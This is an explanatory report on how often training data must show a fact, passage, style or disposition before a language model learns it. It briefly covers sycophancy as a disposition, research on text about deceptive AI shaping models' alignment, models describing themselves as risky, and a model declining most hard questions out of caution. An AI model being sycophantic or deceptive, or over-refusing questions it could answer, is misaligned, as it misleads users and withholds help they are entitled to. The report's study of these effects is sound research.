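# How often must training data show something before a language model learns it? Rare facts, styles and dispositions compared

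## What are facts, styles and dispositions in a language model, and what does it mean to count them?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. To produce text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A model trained to predict the next token can name the author of an essay, recite a famous speech, write like a legal notice, and agree too readily with the user. These abilities and habits all come from training data. Researchers have a much clearer answer for how much data a model needs to learn facts than for how much it needs to learn habits of conduct.

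### How training works

Developers collect training text as documents, such as web pages, scientific papers and files of computer code, and the whole collection is called the corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose training data has all been released, so outsiders can check what went into them. The main training stage uses a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens in roughly 3.9 billion documents, and about three quarters of the tokens come from web pages.

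At each position in a document the model gives its probabilities, and the training program compares them with the token that actually follows. The penalty for a poor prediction is the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

If a model gives "Virginia" a probability of 1% in the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf", the loss at that position is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). At 50% it is 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss.

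This procedure does not distinguish facts from styles or dispositions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the Woolf sentence as one of several examples of what prediction can teach. Predicting "flowers" after a list of roses, dahlias and peonies teaches a model that those are flowers. Repeated sentences like "The professor said that he" may teach it to associate professors with men, even if no document states that association.

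The loss has a built-in relation to counting. Suppose a string of words occurs ten times in the corpus, followed by "yes" seven times and "no" three times. Predicting 70% "yes" and 30% "no" gives the lowest average loss on those occurrences. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls these observed proportions the "empirical next-token distribution". They would be the same if the string occurred ten thousand times with the same split. So the proportions set the target of training, and the number of occurrences affects how close training gets to it. But most long strings occur once or never, so the model has to base its predictions for them on similar text. A large part of the difficulty with dispositions is determining what counts as similar.

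Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining is the first and longest, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Midtraining follows, on a smaller set of selected or synthetic documents (written by other models). Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens and was followed by a short stage on long documents. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training whose data is more specialized than pretraining data and more plentiful than post-training data.

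Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant. Olmo 3 was trained on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The stages overlap in content, since about 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens are instructions with answers. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a small, specific dataset. Many experiments use it because pretraining a model from scratch costs much more.

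### What a model can pick up

A fact is a statement about the world that can be tested with a question, such as that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Researchers count how often a fact appears by counting the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that accuracy rises with this count. The criterion is crude because it includes documents that never state the fact, such as a bookseller's stock list that mentions both Woolf and the book without saying who wrote it.

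A verbatim passage is an exact string of words. For example, a model has memorized the Gettysburg Address if it can continue word for word from the opening, "Four score and seven years ago". A paraphrase of Lincoln's argument in the training data is another document about the speech, but it doesn't count as another occurrence of the passage.

Register is the manner of writing that goes with a kind of situation. Linguists define registers as "situationally characterized text varieties" (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025). *Register Always Matters*, the paper that gives this definition, uses a classifier's labels to divide English web text into nine main registers, ranging from 20 billion tokens of lyrics and poems to 695 billion of wikis and information sites. A recipe, for example, usually has a list of ingredients followed by a string of commands. Recipes show this pattern without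 any document having to state it. Style is a recurring manner of writing that need not belong to any one situation, such as a columnist's short sentences and dry asides on every topic.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. The usual example in this report is sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. The idea comes from human psychology. Following psychologists, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) defines dispositions as underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. It treats traits such as empathy and impulsiveness as dimensions of these tendencies.

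A single reply can't establish a disposition such as agreeing with users, because the user may have been right. An observer has to infer the disposition from behaviour over many prompts, which is why *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) classes dispositions as latent. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that the tendency must reappear when the items, the framing or the task changes. Otherwise the test may have measured a reaction to the questionnaire, such as a readiness to pick one end of the scale whatever the item asks. In practice, a disposition is usually a rate, such as how often the model goes along with the user across 500 varied conversations in which the user asserts something false.

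*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. This definition helps separate register from disposition. Someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends changes register but keeps the same values.

### Where the boundaries blur

A language model can learn "the assistant is polite" as a fact, a style or a disposition. As a fact, it is a statement, perhaps from a product announcement, that the model could later complete on request. As a style, it is a manner of writing that uses "please" and softened requests. As a disposition, it is a tendency to act, which would show if the model stayed considerate when a user turned abusive. A model can have one of these without the others. It might reliably complete the sentence about polite assistants and still give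 curt answers, or it might phrase a cruel remark courteously.

Learning one kind of thing can also lead a model to learn another, which is much of why dispositions are interesting. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ask whether text about AI systems shapes how a model trained on it behaves when it acts as one. They define a model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws on when a prompt assigns it a persona, where "aligned" roughly means in keeping with what its developers intend. On that definition, a news story about a deceptive AI supplies facts and may also shape the model's behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reviews cases where descriptions changed behaviour and cases where behaviour changed descriptions. Some models acted like a chatbot after fine-tuning on a description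 of it, and others described themselves as risky after fine-tuning on risky choices.

### Three meanings of "frequency"

There are at least three ways to count how often a corpus contains an item. Document frequency is the number of documents that contain it. Share is the fraction of the corpus, in documents or tokens, that this content makes up. Exposures are the number of times the item appears during training, in any wording if it is a fact. If each of these documents mentions the item once, exposures equal document frequency times the number of passes through the text.

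Take an invented fact, the opening year of a small bridge, and four ways of training on it.

| Training run | Documents with the fact | All documents | Share of documents | Passes | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 1 million | 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| Ten times as many documents in all | 100 | 10 million | 0.001% | 1 | 100 |
| Whole corpus repeated | 100 | 1 million | 0.01% | 4 | 400 |
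| Fewer documents on the bridge, only those repeated | 25 | 1 million | 0.0025% | 4 for the 25, 1 for the rest | 100 |

Adding unrelated text cuts the share to a tenth and leaves the other two figures unchanged. Repeating the corpus quadruples only the exposures. The last run has a quarter as many documents about the bridge as the baseline but the same number of exposures, so anyone who searched its corpus for the bridge would find 25 pages and underestimate how much training the model got on it. The run with unrelated text added is also ten times as long as the baseline, so if the model failed to recall the year afterwards, either dilution or the amount of other training could explain it.

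In real corpora, too, the amount of text in the source pool can differ from the amount the model sees in training. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates from their web text, cutting it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and then included up to seven copies of the best material. Their source pool holds 137 billion tokens of code, but training used 409 billion, an average of about three exposures per token. Wikipedia and Wikibooks shrank from 3.69 billion tokens in the pool to 2.51 billion in training. A search of the pool would therefore understate the model's exposure to code and overstate its exposure to Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

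For a disposition, the figures can differ even more. Minder and colleagues had a model write short first-person reflections on moral values and inserted them into 51.4 million pretraining documents, about 10% of the total. The reflections average only 53 tokens, so they add just 0.55% to the token count. Either percentage could fairly describe how much of the corpus expresses the persona. In one version of the experiment, each reflection appears twice in training, which makes about 103 million exposures.

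The count also depends on the unit chosen. A question about Virginia Woolf has a fairly definite set of relevant documents. Tice and colleagues generated an average of 2,815 documents for each of 2,671 test questions, showing an AI making the aligned choice. The count is 2,815 if the unit is conduct in one scenario, and about 7.5 million if it is aligned conduct in general. Neither figure is obviously the right one to compare with the number of documents relevant to a fact.

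### Describing a trait and demonstrating it

A document can describe a disposition or demonstrate it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", and then tested whether the models would reply in German when a prompt cast them as Pangolin. The training text for this test contained no demonstrations of the behaviour, such as a transcript in which Pangolin answers an English question in German. Berglund and colleagues describe the contrast as one between declarative and procedural knowledge.

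The loss on a demonstration trains the model to predict tokens that are themselves the behaviour, whereas the loss on a description trains it to predict tokens about the behaviour. For a description to change how the model acts, the model must also generalise from the description to the behaviour.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) includes a matched pair of documents that illustrates the difference. In the paper's invented world, AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages under a charter, and one rule settles certain ties in favour of the crew with more deferrals that quarter. Both documents are company memos about correcting records. One explains the rule and why clerks must not skip it. The other applies the rule to four crews that are tied on 14 runs this year and 18 days since their last job. The crew with four deferrals gets the voyage over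 crews with three, two and one.

Even this careful pair of memos does not fully separate explanation from demonstration. The explanatory memo includes a short hypothetical with two named crews and their deferral counts, and the worked memo reports a decision after the event instead of showing a clerk making it. Much of the literature also falls between the two. The documents of Tice and colleagues include news articles and science fiction in which an AI chooses well, which looks like narrated demonstration. But Minder and colleagues count that work among earlier attempts that never explicitly demonstrated the desired assistant behaviour in pretraining, and they offer their own first-person reflections as the remedy.

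The difference between describing a disposition and demonstrating it matters for counting because the two kinds of document turn up in different searches. An essay complaining about flattering chatbots describes sycophancy, though it may demonstrate the opposite if it is blunt enough. A keyword search would find that essay. It would miss a forum thread in which someone abandons a correct answer under pressure, because the thread demonstrates something close to sycophancy without using the word or involving a chatbot.

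### Two candidate answers

One view is that broad dispositions depend on document counts, as facts do. A model would then be sycophantic to the extent that identifiable documents in its training data express sycophancy. If few documents express a trait, it should be weak; adding more should strengthen it, and removing them should remove it. An investigator could in principle list the documents responsible.

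The rival answer is that a model picks up dispositions from diffuse exposure, as it picks up register. It learns the manner of a forum reply from millions of forum replies, and hardly any single one matters. It might likewise learn to agree readily from many customer-service exchanges, polite emails and encouraging comments, each of which contributes a little. If so, deleting any thousand of them should change almost nothing, and a search for the source of the trait would find no document that stands out. The quantity to measure would be the proportion of agreeable replies within a whole kind of text.

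The number of examples a model needs may differ between traits, and between descriptions of a trait and demonstrations of it. The rule "Never reveal a user's home address" fits in one sentence and may well be learned like a fact, while warmth is much closer to a style.

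## How closely does recall of a fact track the number of documents that mention it?

The idea that dispositions depend on document counts is borrowed from work on facts, so it matters how closely recall of facts tracks those counts. The main evidence comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Nikhil Kandpal and four colleagues, who asked models trivia questions and counted the relevant documents in the models' training data.

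### Counting relevant documents

The documents are counted using entity linking, in which a program finds the people, places and things named in a document and matches each to a database entry, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one poet. Kandpal and colleagues ran such a program over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections and stored a list of the documents that mention each entity. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

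Next they ran the program on the questions and answers of two public quiz sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the program identifies Dante and Florence, and the relevant documents are those in which it found both. If a question named several entities, they kept the one that shared the most documents with the answer. They discarded questions with no relevant documents, since a zero probably meant the program had missed a name. Their data therefore can't show how often a model guesses a fact that is missing from its training data.

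To check the method, they took 300 TriviaQA questions and, for each, read one randomly chosen document that had been counted as relevant. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something related, which gives a precision of about 60%. The stricter figure is the better guide to how many documents supply the answer, so a count of 1,000 probably includes about 330 that do. If that proportion is the same for all facts, the error shifts a curve on a logarithmic scale sideways without changing its slope. But the proportion might differ between rare and common facts, and 300 documents are probably too few to tell.

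The number of documents that mention Dante, or the number that mention Florence, predicts accuracy less well than the number that mention both. Each of the single-entity counts correlates with accuracy across all questions, but that correlation disappears among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. Pages about Florence apparently don't help a model with Dante's birthplace unless they also mention Dante.

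### The curve

Kandpal and colleagues tested open models from two main families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, with four worked examples in the prompt and no reference text to consult. The largest, BLOOM-176B (the number gives its parameters, or weights, in billions), answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly at around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% at around 10,000. A straight line on a logarithmic axis describes this roughly:

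accuracy = a + b log10(n)

Accuracy is roughly a + b log₁₀(n), where n is the number of relevant documents. It rises about 30 points over three tenfold increases in n, so b is about 10. Since accuracy is 25% at n = 10, a is about 15. Doubling the number of documents therefore adds about 3 points, while going from 1,000 documents to 1,001 adds less than a hundredth of a point.

These values come from one model on one quiz. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. Both did badly on rare facts, so the smaller model's accuracy rises much less as the number of relevant documents grows.

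The line fails at both ends, so the true curve must be roughly S-shaped. The line reaches 100% at about 320 million documents and would keep rising after that. At zero documents it falls to minus infinity, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but a model with no relevant documents can still occasionally guess correctly.

Even the straight middle part may be a poor guide to any single fact, because Kandpal and colleagues averaged accuracy over groups of questions, each spanning a tenfold range of counts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) tested directly for a threshold, using models trained on web text with 1% of invented biographies mixed in, some of them far more frequent than others. The threshold, defined as the frequency at which accuracy on the biographies dropped below 80%, fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of about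 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn biographies that were about 14 times rarer. If different facts have different thresholds, average accuracy over many of them will climb gradually even when each one is learned rather suddenly.

### Does the count cause the recall?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They used Natural Questions items that five people had answered and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the trend in models.

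That result is weaker than it first looks, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them. It shows that the rare questions are clear and easy to look up, but not whether anyone could answer them from memory. A companion test with the GPT-Neo models is more useful. When the prompt included the 300-word passage around the answer, the models also did slightly better on rare facts than on common ones. So they could understand the rare questions but lacked the stored answers. Guessing could still explain part of the curve, since the answer to a question about a famous subject may also be the obvious guess.

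Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to any of them, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about equally badly on questions that had few.

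This is good evidence that the documents cause the recall of common facts. It is almost no evidence about rare ones, because the first model seldom recalled them and its score could barely fall. It also doesn't test the slope, b, because the experiment removed all of each question's documents. Testing b would mean deleting nine in ten and looking for a drop of about 10 points. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues responded by reporting only the questions whose documents they had removed, but a comparison with untouched questions would have separated the general decline from the effect of removing the documents.

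Still, few findings about training data come from an intervention this direct. Repeating the experiment for sycophancy would require a list of the documents that express it, which an entity linker can't produce.

### What should the count include?

Later studies have mostly confirmed the relation but changed what they count. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled mentions of entities in English Wikipedia, including nicknames and pronouns, then trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on it. For example, "the team" in an article about a quarterback counts as a mention of the Buffalo Bills. They compared five possible predictors of accuracy, including Wikipedia page views and mentions of the subject alone. The best predictor was the number of text chunks that mention both the subject and the answer, which is Kandpal's measure with cleaner labels.

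Gottesman and colleagues also followed individual facts through training. The billion-parameter model learned about 8% of the facts in the rarest group, which appeared one to ten times in a stretch of training, while it forgot about 5% of the facts that appeared more than a thousand times. The smooth curve is the net result of the model learning some facts and forgetting others.

A subject's fame isn't enough to predict recall of a particular fact about it, so the count has to be of documents that state that fact. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models 1,400 questions of graded obscurity. Some asked for the name of an institution or place and others for the year it opened. For subjects with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the year 47%. For subjects with five editions or fewer, the figures were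 30% and 26%. Fame helps a model learn a bridge's name much more than its opening year, presumably because most pages about a famous bridge never give the year. Models recall the founding years of journals better than the journals' fame would suggest, and those of towns much worse. Li attributes this to where such dates appear, since towns are often mentioned in weather reports and sports results, which don't give a founding date.

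Recall also depends on which name the question uses for the fact's subject, which further complicates the count. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, kept the fact fixed and varied only the name. Asked for David Guetta's occupation, the model Pythia-12B answered "DJ". Asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, it answered "actor". In a preliminary test, 23.7% of such pairs had one right answer and one wrong. Across 13 models, changes in spelling or punctuation reduced accuracy only a little, but aliases and initials reduced it a lot.

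Mentions of a subject under one name seem to help a model answer questions that use another name, though not fully. Nishida and colleagues counted how often the training data mentions each subject under any name and how often under the name in the question. When the question used the subject's usual name, the total count still predicted Pythia-12B's accuracy after they controlled for the count of that name (a partial correlation of 0.15). The count of that name had a partial correlation of about zero once they controlled for the total. When the question used an alternative name, both counts contributed, with partial correlations of 0.15 for the total and 0.06 for the name. These correlations are small, since 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the remaining variation between questions. This is not very surprising, because the study counted mentions of the subject rather than of the fact.

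*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact and language, it counted the documents containing both the subject and the answer as written in that language. The logarithm of this count correlated with the probability of recall at 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens of training, and at 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion, the end of the period studied.

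The correlation of 0.93 applies to groups of facts, because a probability of recall can only be calculated for a group. Grouping hides the variation among individual facts, so the correlation can make the count seem more predictive than it is. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall of individual facts with a simple rule that the model will recall every fact above a certain number of documents and no fact below it. They chose the best cut-off for each language.

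| Language | Best cut-off (documents) | Facts predicted correctly | Facts recalled despite a count below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

These cut-offs are poor estimates of how many documents must mention a fact before the model recalls it. The model recalls around 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would do nearly as well as using the cut-off of 108. In Arabic and Russian, almost all of the errors made using the cut-offs are facts that the model recalled even though their counts were below the cut-off.

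Liu and colleagues explain most of those surprises by transfer from English, meaning that the model learned the fact from English documents and could use it in Arabic. As evidence, they show that the model's internal representations of these facts are closer to the English versions than are its representations of equally rare facts that it got wrong. A search in the language of the question can therefore miss documents the model learned from. Many of the surprises involve a small set of possible answers, such as continents or religions, so lucky guesses probably account for some of them too.

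### A change inside the model

All of this concerns answers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether frequency also changes the way a model stores facts. As a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it represents the name internally as a long list of numbers, s, and eventually produces another list, o, from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation in between is complicated. For some kinds of fact, though, one simple formula approximates it for nearly every musician:

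o ≈ Ws + b

W is a table of numbers, and b is a list of numbers (unrelated to the slope above). Both stay the same for every musician and instrument. When such a formula works, the relation has a linear representation.

Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples for each of 24 relations, such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive. They then used the formula to edit the model's representation of a subject, for instance to represent Miles Davis as a guitarist, and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match, in this case to "guitar". The fraction of successful edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occur together in training, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the object's.

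The success rate was reliably above 90% once the pairs in a relation occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It made no difference when in training a relation reached that count. A relation with enough occurrences already had a good linear representation after 41 billion of about 2 trillion tokens, the earliest point tested.

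A model doesn't need a thousand occurrences to learn a fact, however. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B could name the constellation of a given star 84% of the time, although star and constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. Edits to that relation worked just 44% of the time, so the model recalled these facts without storing them in linear form, or at least without a single formula for all of them. The thresholds are also averages over whole relations in three models.

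This is at most suggestive for dispositions. A persona vector, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, is also a linear structure, and it would be useful to know how much text it takes to form one. Merullo and colleagues studied only facts, partly because facts are easier to count, and left associations such as the one between pilots and men for later work.

### Model size and frequency together

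Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models recall more, but they treated size and document count separately. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put both in one equation. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change (about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications) to school dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works). An automated service checked whether the references existed and had the right details, and another model judged their relevance. The resulting quality score runs from 0 to 1. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was:

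quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ is S-shaped, unlike the straight line. Small models asked about obscure topics fall on its flat lower part, where most of what they produce is invented. The smallest Llama model gave nine political science references, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years.

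In the steepest part of the S-shaped curve, a tenfold increase in S adds about 11 points of quality, close to the 10 points for BLOOM. The match may be a coincidence, because S counts works on a topic, and a larger topic has both more works to remember and more mentions of each. Smith and colleagues also had no access to the models' training data and used a catalogue as a stand-in. Kandpal and colleagues' results lend this substitution some support, since counts of relevant documents in their five collections ranked the questions in much the same order (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). However, the models chose which references to list, and presumably listed the ones they knew best.

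In this fit, a tenfold increase in parameters makes up for a topic being roughly 1,600 times rarer. Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality, and topic frequency explains another 18%. The remaining 40% is due to everything else, including differences in training between models of the same size.

Another result from Smith and colleagues fits the idea of a threshold that falls as models grow. The real papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A smaller study of 100 generated references, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), also found much higher accuracy for heavily cited papers, and citation counts explained 56% of the variance.

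Li used the relation between size and recall to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. For 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy on the benchmark rose by 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and size explained 91% of the variance. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by the weakest of six reference models that could answer them, and the gain from size differed greatly between tiers.

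| Tier | Weakest reference model that answers correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion) | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Nearly all the models recall the tier 1 facts, and hardly any of the open models recall the tier 7 facts, so size makes little difference at either end. This pattern is partly built in, because reference models were used to define the tiers. It still shows how S-shaped curves, one for each level of rarity, can add up to a nearly straight line.

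Newer models do not recall measurably more facts than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The corresponding gain on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, was about 2 points a month. Recall therefore seems to depend on a model's capacity as well as its data.

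Scores like these depend partly on how often a model declines to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's benchmark and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%, but Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model. Much of the drop is probably due to caution, which post-training had strengthened, rather than lost knowledge.

### Has the forecast about rare facts held?

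Kandpal and colleagues thought more text would do little to help models learn rare facts, and on the rough line above, five times as many relevant documents would add only 7 points. They also plotted BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. The relationship was almost exactly linear (R² = 0.98). If it continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match humans, or a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15. Both are far beyond the size of any existing model.

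Recent models still recall rare facts less reliably than common ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly give the same answers to common factual questions, and uses rare facts as a harder test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 for its references on climate change and 0.43 for those on rural school dropout. Li's data also show no substitute for model size.

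The number looks much too high, and Li's tier 6 shows how such an extrapolation can fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro answers 16.5% of the tier 6 questions. If each tenfold increase in parameters added 7.7 points, a model would need about 6 quintillion parameters to reach 67%. GPT-5.5 scores 67.4%, yet nobody has built a model that large. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5.5's size, and Li's estimate of 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters is not an independent check because it comes from the model's score on this same benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro also rises to 46.4%, with no added parameters, when it reasons at length before answering.

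The extrapolation probably went wrong by extending a straight line from the flat lower part of an S-shaped curve. The BLOOM models had at most 176 billion parameters and knew few of the rare facts, so each increase in size improved recall only slightly. Larger models may have reached the steep part of the curve. They have also trained on several trillion tokens, compared with hundreds of billions for BLOOM's generation, so a fact with fewer than 100 relevant documents in BLOOM's corpus may have many more in a current one. Rerunning Kandpal's set of rare questions would test this directly, but neither Li nor Smith and colleagues did so.

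Forecasts from S-shaped fits are far lower. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their printed coefficients give about 33 trillion. These figures are roughly 20 to 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro and at least 20,000 times smaller than a quintillion. The best models still correctly answer only 22% to 28% of Li's hardest tier, and some of those answers are guesses.

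## How many repetitions lead a model to memorize a passage word for word?

Copies of a passage are easier to count than mentions of a fact, because a program can find every copy by searching the corpus for an exact string, without matching names to entities. It can also check for memorization by comparing a model's output with the original token by token. As expected, counts do predict verbatim memorization, but the number of exact copies is a poorer measure of exposure than it seems.

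### Testing for a memorized passage

The usual test is to give a model the opening of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it exactly when given the k tokens that come right before it in the training data. The model picks the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and a model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

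In their experiments s was 50 tokens long, about 25 words, and all 50 had to match. This is an exact match, and a single changed comma makes the model fail. Approximate matches allow small differences. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used edit similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

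A continuation counted as a match if it scored above 0.8. Another measure, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the true continuation. Unrelated passages from old books score about 0.18, so a score at that level means no memorization.

How many repetitions seem necessary depends on the test. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of generating 50 correct tokens in a row when sampling. At 99% per token, the chance is about 61%. A modest improvement in the loss can therefore turn a passage the model almost never reproduces into one it usually reproduces. This calculation doesn't apply when the program always picks the most probable token, but the continuation can still diverge from the passage if the model ranks a wrong token highest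 at just one position.

### The first curves

Researchers became interested in repetition while trying to clean up training data. Lee and colleagues found that C4, a collection of web text, contained one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two versions with most of the duplicates removed, then had each model write 100,000 texts with no prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens a model wrote were part of a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from its training data. For the models trained on the cleaned versions, the figure was between 0.1% and 0.2%.

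*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) compared how often each 100-character string occurred in the training data with how often it appeared in text that the models generated freely. A string with ten copies in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. A model that matched the proportions in its training data would generate it only ten times as often. At every count, the models generated strings less often than those proportions would predict, and the shortfall was by far the largest for strings with few copies. Much of this is probably because token probabilities multiply, so a small gain on each token becomes a large gain over a whole string.

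Carlini and colleagues then made the first comprehensive measurement of memorization across a whole training set. They studied the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. A random sample of the Pile would contain almost no heavily duplicated text, so they grouped passages by number of copies, in narrow ranges such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and took 1,000 passages from each range. They did this for ten passage lengths, which gave about 500,000 passages with 2 to 900 copies each.

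The fraction of passages that the models could complete rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, while the 2.7-billion-parameter model, given 150 tokens of context, completed 53.6% of passages with 100 copies. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the fraction completed by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

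A model can complete some predictable text without having seen it, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Their test undercounts copying, however, because one opening can have several continuations in a corpus. For passages with 100 copies, about twice as many outputs matched some text in the Pile as matched the expected continuation.

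The straight line did not hold throughout when Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on T5, a family of models that learn by filling in deleted words. T5 was more likely to memorize passages with 138 to 158 copies than those with 159 to 196, apparently because the first group consisted mostly of blank space. Passages that are common on the web differ in content from rare ones, so a curve based on naturally occurring repetition mixes the effect of repetition with the effect of content.

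### Inserting passages at random

Researchers can test the effect of repetition by choosing passages, assigning each a random number of copies and training a model on the result. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They inserted book and Wikipedia excerpts, invented biographies and test questions into a web corpus. Most items appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before training, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted text, so that stray copies would not make the counts wrong. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, which had 100 billion tokens.

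Memorization increased with the number of copies, and because that number was assigned to passages at random, this is good evidence that repetition causes memorization. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on it, but exact reproduction became detectable only at 16 copies. The smaller model needed more copies, and both models needed more when the rest of the corpus was larger.

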